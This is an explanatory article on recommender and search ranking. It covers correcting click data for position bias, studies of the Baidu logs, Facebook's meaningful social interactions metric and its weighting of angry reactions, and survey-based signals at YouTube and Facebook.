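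Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company, and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. Their method finds the past experiments whose daily effects over the first 20 days were most similar to those of a new experiment. It then fits a regression to only those experiments to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. The method needs only group averages, so it takes seconds or minutes, while working with individual users' data can take hours or days. The researchers report that it predicted better than comparable methods on DoorDash's archive.

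Its accuracy depends on having similar experiments in the archive, so it may be least accurate for new kinds of changes, when a company most needs a forecast. Also, 55 days may be too short to measure a long-term effect. At Pandora, a test of that length would have missed about two-thirds of the effect of ads on listening.

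## Correcting click data for position bias, 2016 to 2026

Position bias distorts the clicks from which a ranker learns. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) listed the drawbacks of several existing ways to deal with it. Preference pairs inferred from skipped links tend to reverse the current ranking. Click models need many searches for the same query, but someone searching their own files may type a query only once. Shuffling the results removes the bias, but people get worse results in the meantime.

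Their own method, inverse propensity weighting, keeps the click model but uses it only to decide how much each click should count. If a quarter of users look at a given rank, a click there counts four times, once for the user who clicked and three times for similar users who never looked. Propensity is the statisticians' term for the probability of observing something.

### Why the weights work

Suppose the loss of a ranking is the sum of the ranks of its relevant results, so that lower is better:

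loss = Σ rank(d) × r(d)

Here r(d) is 1 if document d is relevant to this user and 0 if it isn't. Let o(d) be 1 if the user looks at d and 0 otherwise. The probability of looking, p(d), depends on where the old ranker put the document. If users click exactly the relevant results they look at, a click means that o(d) × r(d) = 1. To estimate the loss of a new ranking, take each clicked document, divide its new rank by p(d), and add up:

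estimated loss = Σ rank(d) × r(d) × o(d) / p(d)

The average value of o(d) is p(d), so the two cancel:

average estimate = Σ rank(d) × r(d) × p(d) / p(d) = Σ rank(d) × r(d) = loss

This requires p(d) to be positive for every relevant document. If nobody looks at a relevant document, it gets no clicks, and weighting zero clicks still gives zero. For irrelevant documents p(d) doesn't matter, because r(d) is 0. The method also doesn't require knowing whether users ignored an unclicked result or never saw it.

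For example, suppose pages C and D are both relevant. The old ranker puts C first, where everyone looks, and D fourth, where a quarter of users look. A new ranker would put D first and C second.

| | True loss | Average estimate from raw clicks | Average estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking (C first, D fourth) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| New ranking (D first, C second) | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |

Raw clicks favor the old ranking because C gets four times as many clicks as D. The weights correct this only on average. In any single search, the weighted estimate for the new ranking is either 2 (the user clicks only C) or 6 (the user clicks both), never the correct value of 3. The smaller p is, the more the estimate varies.

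Joachims and his co-authors built the weights into the ranking SVM. Each click becomes a training example, and the penalty for ranking other candidates above the clicked document is multiplied by 1/p. In tests with simulated clicks, the weighted model came close to one trained on complete relevance grades as the number of clicks grew. The unweighted model stopped improving because more data doesn't remove position bias. With few clicks, the unweighted model was better because large weights add noise.

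The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum for p. With a minimum of 0.1, a click at p = 0.02 counts 10 times instead of 50. Clipping reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Oosterhuis pointed out in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) that most papers in the field emphasize that their estimates are unbiased but use clipped weights in their experiments.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

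In the earlier position-based model example, item A's 30 clicks at rank 1 count as 30, and item B's 15 clicks at rank 4, where p = 0.25, count as 60.

Suppose that half of users look at rank 4. B's 15 clicks should then count as 30, which makes the two items equally relevant. A ranker that uses 0.25 counts them as 60, twice the correct number, and puts B first. If the true p is instead 0.25 and the estimate is 0.5, B's clicks count as 30 when they should count as 60, so B ties with A when it should rank first. This is still a smaller error than using the raw clicks, which put A ahead by two to one.

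In the simulations, underestimating small values of p could do real harm, because it can overcorrect for the bias and adds noise by giving a few clicks too much weight. Overestimating them was tolerable, though it leaves some of the original bias in place.

### How to estimate p

Only the ratios between the values of p matter for comparing rankers. If every p is 20% too high, every estimated loss shrinks by the same factor, and the order of the rankers stays the same. So it is enough to estimate how much less often users look at, for example, rank 5 than rank 1.

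A search engine can measure position bias directly by swapping results at random. In a small share of searches, it exchanges the top result with the one at a randomly chosen lower rank. If pages that normally come first get 40 clicks per 100 showings at rank 1 and 8 per 100 at rank 5, then p, the probability that a user looks at a result, is 8/40, or 0.2, times as high at rank 5 as at rank 1.

A company may not need swaps if its logs already contain the same page at different ranks, for example because an A/B test compared two rankers. Using these logs doesn't change what users see, but it assumes that the page moved for reasons unrelated to its relevance. If a search engine moves a news story up on the day many people want to read it, the extra clicks will look like an effect of position. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that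 pages in the logs they studied had often moved for reasons related to relevance.

It is also possible to estimate p and relevance together, by looking for the values that best explain the clicks. A method called regression-based expectation-maximization starts with guesses, say p = 0.25 at rank 4 and a relevance of 0.6 for item B. When a user doesn't click B, they either didn't look or looked and didn't want it. Given the guesses, the probability of no click is 1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85, and:

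P(looked, given no click) = 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.85 = 12%

P(relevant, given no click) = 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.85 = 53%

So even if a user doesn't click B, B is still more likely than not to have been relevant to them. The method uses these percentages as partial labels, estimates p and relevance again, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

Two-tower models, which are popular in industry, do the same job with two neural networks. One takes the item's features as input, and the other takes its position and sometimes other circumstances, such as device type. During training, the two outputs together predict the click. Companies then use only the first network to rank results.

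### The test on a live search engine

Joachims and colleagues tried their method on a search engine for scientific articles whose production ranker used hand-crafted weights. For a week they swapped the top result with a random one from the first 21, which gave estimates of p as low as about 0.12. They then trained two ranking SVMs on 7,192 clicks collected over 21 days, one with inverse propensity weights and one without. They compared the rankers by interleaving and counted how often the weighted model won a query.

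| Opponent of the weighted model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Unweighted model | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The second row is more informative because the two models learned from the same clicks and differed only in the weights. The experiment covers one specialized site with a fairly weak baseline ranker, so it provides little evidence of how much a large web search engine would gain.

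### The Baidu data

Most later studies used simulated clicks, which follow whatever rules the researchers choose. Baidu, the Chinese search company, made a more realistic test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. For evaluation, experts graded the relevance of 397,572 query-document pairs. The team that released the data tried four correction methods and found that, overall, they did no better than ignoring position bias.

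Hager and colleagues had reasons to doubt that test. Random orderings of the graded documents scored better than any of the team's models. More than a fifth of the results in the logs were boxes of related searches or entries without content. Hager and colleagues removed these, computed new features, and tuned each method separately. They trained most of their rankers on a sample of about 1.8 million sessions.

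They measured discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, using the experts' grades. These are the scores with their own features, for three training objectives:

| What the model learns to predict | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users click each result, one at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Which results in the list get the clicks | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| The order of pairs, with more weight on pairs that matter most for the score (LambdaRank) | 8.23 | 8.22 |

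Random order scored 6.69. Correcting for position changed the score by at most about 0.1, sometimes lowering it, while changing the training objective raised it by up to 0.7. The same pattern held for two other sets of features. The corrections did improve click prediction on all three sets.

More surprisingly, BM25 scored 9.54 without any tuning, better than every model trained on clicks. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by how often they contain the words of the query, with more credit for rare words. Some of the click-trained models even had BM25's score as an input.

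Hager and colleagues also trained language models from scratch, and the corrections raised or lowered these models' scores by larger amounts. The best model scored 8.48 without any correction, and adding inverse propensity weights lowered its score to 7.45. *RewardRank* (2025) later reached 8.42 on the same data by learning to predict whether a whole list of results would get any click, but this is still well below BM25.

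### Why the corrections didn't help

Hager and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that there was no position bias. They estimated p in four ways, three using pages that appeared at several ranks and one using joint estimation, and got similar curves that fell steeply from the top rank.

The training data may have been too different from the test data. Only 12.7% of the graded queries occur in the training logs, where they make up less than 0.1% of the queries. The models also learned from the ten results that Baidu showed, while the graded documents came from the top 1,000 candidates and included much worse ones. BM25 may have done so well because counting matching words is a good way to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, though it may not help much in predicting which of ten good results a user will prefer.

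Experts and users may also want different things, as they did for the query "adobe". *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes that clicks reflect how well a document matches the query, but also its authority, quality, attractiveness and practical usefulness. If so, a ranker could improve for users while its score on the experts' grades stays the same or falls.

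These two explanations apply to corrected and uncorrected models alike, so they explain the low scores of all the models trained on clicks better than they explain why correction made so little difference. That may have more to do with Baidu's existing ranker. Hager and colleagues found that the best-scoring methods also agreed closely with Baidu's own order. When a search engine already puts the most relevant pages first, a model that confuses position with relevance can still rank well.

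Baidu's users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model assumes, although in simulations the simple correction usually helps even then. An interleaved test like the one from 2016 would be better evidence than the experts' grades, but only Baidu could run it.

### When relevance and position can be told apart

Suppose a search engine always puts A first and B fourth, and B gets 15 clicks per 100 showings. At least three explanations fit this equally well:

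| Share of users who look at rank 4 | Relevance of B | Clicks per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 15 |
| 50% | 30% | 15 |
| 100% | 15% | 15 |

More data would make the estimate of 15 clicks more precise but would not help distinguish between the rows. A model can therefore predict clicks perfectly and still be wrong about which item is better.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, proved when click logs contain enough information to recover relevance under the position-based model. They represent each rank as a dot and connect two dots if the logs contain the same item at both ranks. Relevance can be recovered, up to a constant factor, if and only if there is a path between every two dots. Not every item has to appear at more than one rank. For example, one page that appeared at ranks 1 and 2 and another that appeared at ranks 2 and 3 are enough to connect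 all three ranks.

The condition is harder to meet when attention depends on more than rank. Users may be more likely to notice a video than a text link, for example, so each combination of rank and result type needs its own dot. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, Chen and colleagues found 20,704 such combinations, which formed 2,900 unconnected groups. Making a click model more realistic can therefore make it impossible to fit correctly.

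They also simulated clicks from a data set with two unconnected groups. Three common methods predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but the correlation between estimated and true relevance was only 0.58 to 0.83. Adding one well-chosen swap to connect the groups raised the correlation to between 0.98 and 1. When swaps aren't possible, researchers can instead assume that users are equally likely to look at two similar positions, such as ranks 3 and 4. This gave a correlation of 0.975, but it works less well the more the positions differ.

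Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, showed that the effect of position can be measured by comparing similar items instead of identical ones. If a page at rank 1 and another at rank 4 have nearly the same features, their relevance should be nearly the same, so the difference in their clicks measures the effect of position. But the more features a model uses, the fewer pages are similar enough to compare.

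The same paper investigates why two-tower models tend to learn less from the logs of better rankers. It finds that the old ranker does no harm if the click model describes users correctly and the data can separate the effects of position and relevance. If the click model is wrong, the old ranker can make its errors worse. Suppose the old ranker put certain pages first because of a business rule, users liked those pages, and the new model has no record of the rule. The pages' features don't account for the extra clicks, so the new model attributes them to rank 1 and overestimates position bias. In simulations, giving more weight to items shown at ranks where the old ranker seldom put them removed the error added by the old ranker, but not the error from the wrong click model. This doesn't work if the old ranker never varies its order.

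Even with ideal data, weighting can't correct every kind of behavior. Oosterhuis proved that methods which transform each click and average the results can be unbiased only if the click probability is a straight-line function of relevance:

P(click) = α × relevance + β

Both α and β may depend on how the page displays the item, but not on the item's relevance. Position bias fits this form, with α = p and β = 0. Trust bias also fits, with a larger β near the top of the page to account for clicks that users make regardless of relevance.

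The method does not fit users who compare all the results and pick one. Suppose the chance of clicking a page is its relevance divided by the total relevance of the list. A page with a relevance of 0.6, listed with one other page of relevance 0.2, gets the click 75% of the time. Halving its relevance to 0.3 lowers this only to 60%, so no fixed weight can recover the relevance from the clicks. This limits the method in practice, since Joachims's 2002 data suggested that users pick the most promising of the links they see.

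Newer methods try to relax the requirements. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) argues that one p per rank is too simple because people have different interests and devices, and proposes weights that also depend on the user. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage correction that needs neither estimates of p nor randomized results, and reports better rankings than existing methods on benchmark and industrial data. It also warns against using raw clicks to choose a model's settings, which contain the same bias and can favor a worse ranker.

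*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with logs from a ranker that never varied its order. It weights each click by the item's click probability under the new ranker divided by its click probability under the old one. If moving B to rank 1 would raise its click probability from 15% to 60%, each of B's logged clicks counts four times. The error is small if the ratios are accurate, but the 60% has to come from a model. In the example where B was always fourth, its click probability at rank 1 could be 60%, 30% or 15%, and it is impossible to tell which from the log.

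Because many values may fit the same clicks, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, train a model to give a range of plausible values for each p and each item's relevance. In simulations, the ranges for p centered on the true values, while an ordinary single-estimate model underestimated p at the first three ranks. A company could treat a wide range as a warning to collect more varied data before trusting a new ranker. The researchers caution that there is no objective way to check whether the ranges are as wide as they should be.

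## Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric, 2018 to 2021

Correcting for position bias makes a ranker's predictions more accurate, but a company still has to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Facebook had to make that decision quickly in late 2017. Throughout that year, people commented, liked and reshared less. They also wrote fewer posts of their own, a decline that had gone on for years despite the company's efforts to reverse it. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, September 2021).

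Teams that studied the problem never found the cause, but they suspected that the feed contained too much video and other professional content. An employee suggested another cause in a 2018 presentation that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in Gizmodo. Because a ranked feed rarely shows people posts from friends they have little in common with, adding such friends has almost no downside, so people may add many of them and then share less about their personal lives. Some colleagues disagreed.

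On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that the feed would favor "meaningful interactions" between people. Adam Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses, whose reach would probably fall. Facebook would also continue to demote posts that beg for reactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with others. The company's training videos and memos also gave a business reason for the change, to reverse the fall in engagement.

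### The leaked documents

Most of what outsiders know about the metric comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied before leaving the company in May 2021. Her lawyers gave the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and gave Congress copies with most employees' names removed.

The documents are good evidence about the formula, since some of them list its weights and several newsrooms found nearly the same numbers in them. They are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on harmful content said that many of them are posts on Workplace, the company's internal social network, where anyone could comment on anything, often without knowing much about it. Without names and job titles, it is hard to tell the findings of the team responsible from a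 passing remark.

The record is also incomplete. Gizmodo published 37 of the documents on ranking but left out two parts of an internal series explaining the metric because they contained sensitive information.

### Choosing the weights

Facebook decided in November 2017 to make meaningful social interactions, or MSI, the goal of News Feed. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article, describes a note from December 21 in which staff explained how they had set the weights in "a little over one month". They used two main kinds of evidence:

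- **Surveys.** Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about who responded to them than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.
- **Experiments.** Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of response.

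Facebook therefore gave comments weight partly because they encouraged the post's author to post again. This suited the company, which was worried about the decline in original posts, but it isn't evidence that other people enjoyed reading the exchange. Jenna Burrell, of the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the research seemed limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

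These were the weights for the first half of 2018, combining Metz's account with the one in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A message or reshare could also qualify if it included a photo or video. Replies to event invitations were worth 15 points according to CNN and CBS, and up to 30 according to the Journal.

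To account for closeness, Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

### A photo and a quarrel

Two invented posts with 130 interactions each illustrate what these weights reward. One is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and all its interactions come from friends and are assumed to count in full. The other is a Page's post about immigration, with strangers arguing in the comments.

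| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Quarrel: number | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 | 8 | 120 | 10 | 150 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Total | | 130 | 380 | 130 | 2,170 |
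| After the closeness adjustment | | | 380 | | 651 |

The quarrel scores much higher, even though interactions between strangers count for less than a third as much as those between friends. If it were between friends, it would win by almost six to one. Most of its points come from the long comments, each worth 9 points even from a stranger, as much as nine likes from friends. These comments accumulate because people answer each other's insults, and six people writing ten each would be enough to produce them.

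The real ranker used predicted interactions and thousands of other signals, so the actual gap would differ. But the formula had no term for whether a comment was friendly. In an internal report from December 2019, a researcher pointed out that people who commented to complain about a post didn't know Facebook counted their comments as a reason to show them more posts like it.

### Effects on activity

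In tests in August 2018, Facebook found that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a later note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose in 2018. Both can be true if people spent more time in the feed and less in the rest of Facebook.

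The effect on quality was mixed. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had become worse, while Facebook's activity measures were rising.

The metric also worked badly in some countries. In April 2018, Facebook found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, the company had switched 11 countries to a mix of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook. The company may have run out of easy gains without losing the earlier ones.

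### Publishers and political parties

Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned. The measurement firm Comscore found that traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018.

That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed post, about things white people are guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticized BuzzFeed or argued about race. Even at 15 points each, 16,000 comments are worth 240,000 likes before the adjustment for closeness. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people, and Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

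Peretti had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed, but Facebook's own data partly supported his complaint. In November 2018, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. This doesn't prove that the negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story may attract both. Even so, the correlation may have been enough reason for publishers to write more stories that drew negative comments.

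Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

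Immorlica and colleagues' model would predict this, since producers who would rather avoid tricks still need them to keep up with rivals. But the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, so the effect of the ranking change can't be separated from that of the conflict.

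### The angry reaction

Before the launch, an employee asked whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts (Nieman Lab, 2021). The employee explained that news of someone buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a post about one political figure punching another would get angry reactions worth five likes each. A colleague replied that this was possible.

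In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing political or health misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political content. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article, trace what happened to the weight:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
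| September 2020 | 0 |

The first two cuts applied equally to all the emoji reactions. In 2019, staff proposed giving them different weights, but managers rejected the idea at the last minute because they did not want to rank one emotion above another. Some employees also defended anger, saying that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. However, research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Zuckerberg had once publicly told a user to press the angry face to signal dislike, but under the formula, pressing it led Facebook to show more posts of that kind.

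The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the "love" reaction influenced the feed far more than the "angry" reaction because people used it 25 to 30 times as often. The totals support this. Facebook counted 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones a week, so at five points each, love contributed 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. But the totals don't determine which posts benefit, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts Facebook was trying to limit, where they could have a large effect.

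After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. Merrill and Oremus don't report the size of these effects. The angry reaction may not explain the whole improvement, because the same revision raised the weight of "love" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments. People had been posting comments such as a lone full stop, worth 15 points each, to push content up the feed. In the invented quarrel, removing the angry reaction's points lowers the score only from 651 to 606, because most of the points come from long comments.

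Facebook also demoted harmful posts, often by cutting their scores in half. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, and a post with that score would still rank first after its score was halved.

### Predicted reshares

The formula also counted the engagement a post was predicted to get after the viewer reshared it, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". Suppose the model predicts that a viewer's own response to a post will be worth 1 point, that the viewer has a 2% chance of resharing it, and that a reshare would lead to 100 points of comments and further reshares. The downstream part is then worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, twice as much as the viewer's own response. This favored posts that spread easily, and Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually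 common among reshares.

In spring 2020, Facebook removed the downstream part of the metric for posts about civic topics and health, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending the change. According to her notes from an April 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so approval of a fix to the metric depended on its effect on that same metric.

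The limits of the partial fix are clear from Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked note about countries at risk of violence. The system that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries, so the team planned to test removing the downstream part for all posts. The plan was a one-month test with 1% of users in each of four groups:

1. No change.
2. Slower distribution for posts moving quickly through reshares.
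3. Less distribution for posts at least two reshares away from the original.
4. No downstream part for any post.

The team preferred measures like these because they don't require anyone to judge individual posts. It would track inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions. In the comments, a colleague asked whether evidence from outside the United States showed that posts further down a chain of reshares were more harmful. The reply cited Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where Facebook had already begun demoting such posts and had found that this reduced inflammatory content.

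### Facebook's defense

The MSI formula changed how much each signal counted in Facebook's ranking, though a company spokeswoman told CNN that it was not a "sea change" because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares. Mosseri confirmed that earlier use in his 2018 announcement.

The spokeswoman also said that Facebook had run three tests before launch, using different strengths of the scale on some users. But these tests couldn't measure how publishers and political parties would respond, a limit that Hohnhold and colleagues had noted for any experiment that splits users into groups. Much of the harm that Facebook's researchers later described came from that response.

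Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the problems. Andy Stone, a spokesman, argued that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His argument addresses the claim that Facebook caused those divisions, but not the internal researchers' narrower claim that the formula rewarded harsh and misleading posts. Outside experiments have since tested whether engagement ranking changes users' attitudes.

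Investors sued the company over its public statements. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim about Zuckerberg's description of the 2018 change as a success, because the investors had not alleged facts showing that the statement was false or that he didn't believe it. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the leaked documents describe the metric accurately.

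By then, Facebook was relying less on the metric for political posts. In August, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that tests would give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. People in the tests said in surveys that they saw less content they didn't find valuable, and Facebook extended the change worldwide in July 2022.

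The wider effort to show less politics also had drawbacks. According to Social Media Today's summary of later Journal reporting, publishers Facebook rated as high quality lost more views than less trusted ones, and users' complaints about misinformation rose.

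## Ranking by what users say they value, up to 2026

When Facebook gave less weight to predicted comments on political posts, it needed other evidence of what people wanted to see. The most direct way to get it is to ask them. But a large platform shows billions of items, and few people will answer questions about them, so the company has to predict the answers it doesn't get. This usually takes three steps:

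1. Ask a random sample of users about an item they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time.
2. Train a model to predict the answers from what the company already knows about the user and the item, often including its own predictions of clicks and viewing time.
3. Run the model on every item the system might show, and add the predicted answer to the ranking score with its own weight.

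Suppose video A has an engagement score of 0.50 and a 30% chance that the viewer would call it worthwhile, while video B has 0.42 and 60%. If the survey prediction is added to the engagement score with a weight of 0.3, B ranks first, 0.60 to 0.59. With a weight of 0.2, A ranks first, 0.56 to 0.54. Surveys give the company better evidence, but it still has to decide how much weight to give them.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) records what 18 people from platforms and universities said at a workshop. Five of the seven platforms represented already used such predictions. Most likes and comments come from a small share of users, so a random survey has the advantage of also reaching people who rarely press any button.

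### YouTube's satisfaction measures

YouTube made watch time its main signal in 2012. Critics inside and outside the company said that this rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, according to the Bloomberg report *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The company had also introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time". People familiar with the plans said that this metric affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to producers, although YouTube had not settled how it worked.

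In 2021, YouTube described a measure called "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only the time spent on videos with four or five stars counts. If someone watches random clips for 40 minutes and gives them two stars, then watches a 10-minute language lesson and gives it five, the valued watchtime is 10 minutes. YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone it didn't ask, and checks the predictions against some real answers kept out of the training data.

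The wording of a rating scale matters because most people give high ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms find it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey therefore used mostly positive options, ranging from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) described how YouTube's ranker predicted both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals, for each candidate video. The ranker multiplied these predictions in a weighted formula, and engineers tuned the weights by hand.

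The technical difficulty was that one neural network had to make all these predictions. When the tasks have little in common, what the network learns for one can make it worse at another. Zhao and colleagues gave the network several smaller parts, called experts, and let each task learn its own mixture of them. The rating prediction could then rely on different experts from the click prediction. In live tests, they compared two larger networks with a smaller one of the standard design:

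| Network | Time spent watching recommended videos | Satisfaction in surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard design | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Same computing cost, eight experts | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Both measures rose, so YouTube didn't have to give up viewing time to get better ratings. But the gains came from more accurate predictions. Changing the weights on the same predictions is more likely to improve one measure at the expense of the other.

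### Facebook's "worth your time" surveys

By December 2015, Facebook was using surveys to understand viral posts. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) still listed likes, clicks, comments and shares among the main factors in its ranking. Facebook made more use of survey answers in its ranking in 2019, and *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced two changes that May.

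In one survey, Facebook asked people to list their closest friends, then looked for patterns among close friends, such as appearing in the same photos or checking in at the same places. It used the patterns to predict other people's close friends and rank those friends' posts higher. In another survey, it asked people whether posts were worth their time and used the answers to rank links. It extended this to photos and videos in August 2019.

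Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, argued that surveys give a more complete picture than engagement because people mostly answer them outside the moment of reacting to a post. Facebook planned to ask which posts people found inspirational, which topics they wanted more or less of, and what they disliked about posts that drew many angry reactions. Angry reactions had once raised a post's score under the meaningful social interactions formula.

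One of the few public figures on the effect of this kind of ranking comes from an internal Facebook test in 2020. Adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### When more time means less benefit

Surveys are useful for ranking only if people's behavior differs from what they would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this difference mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

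In the model, a user looks at items one after another and has two sets of preferences. After each item, the considered side wants another one with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side can still keep the user going, and each item triggers this with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. An item is worth v to the considered side until it has had enough and nothing after that. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. On average:

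items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Let W be 1 and v be 1.5, so that each wanted item brings a net benefit of 0.5 and each extra item costs 1. A company starts with q = 0.9 and p = 0 and tries three changes:

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Items viewed | Benefit |
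|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

An A/B test on session length would show the same 40% gain for the second and third feeds, although one raises the user's benefit and the other nearly eliminates it. In the last row, a visit would leave the user 4 points worse off, so the user's considered side decides not to visit. A company that kept raising p would see engagement climb steadily to 15 items, where the benefit is zero, and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this collapse to people quitting "cold turkey" after being among the heaviest users.

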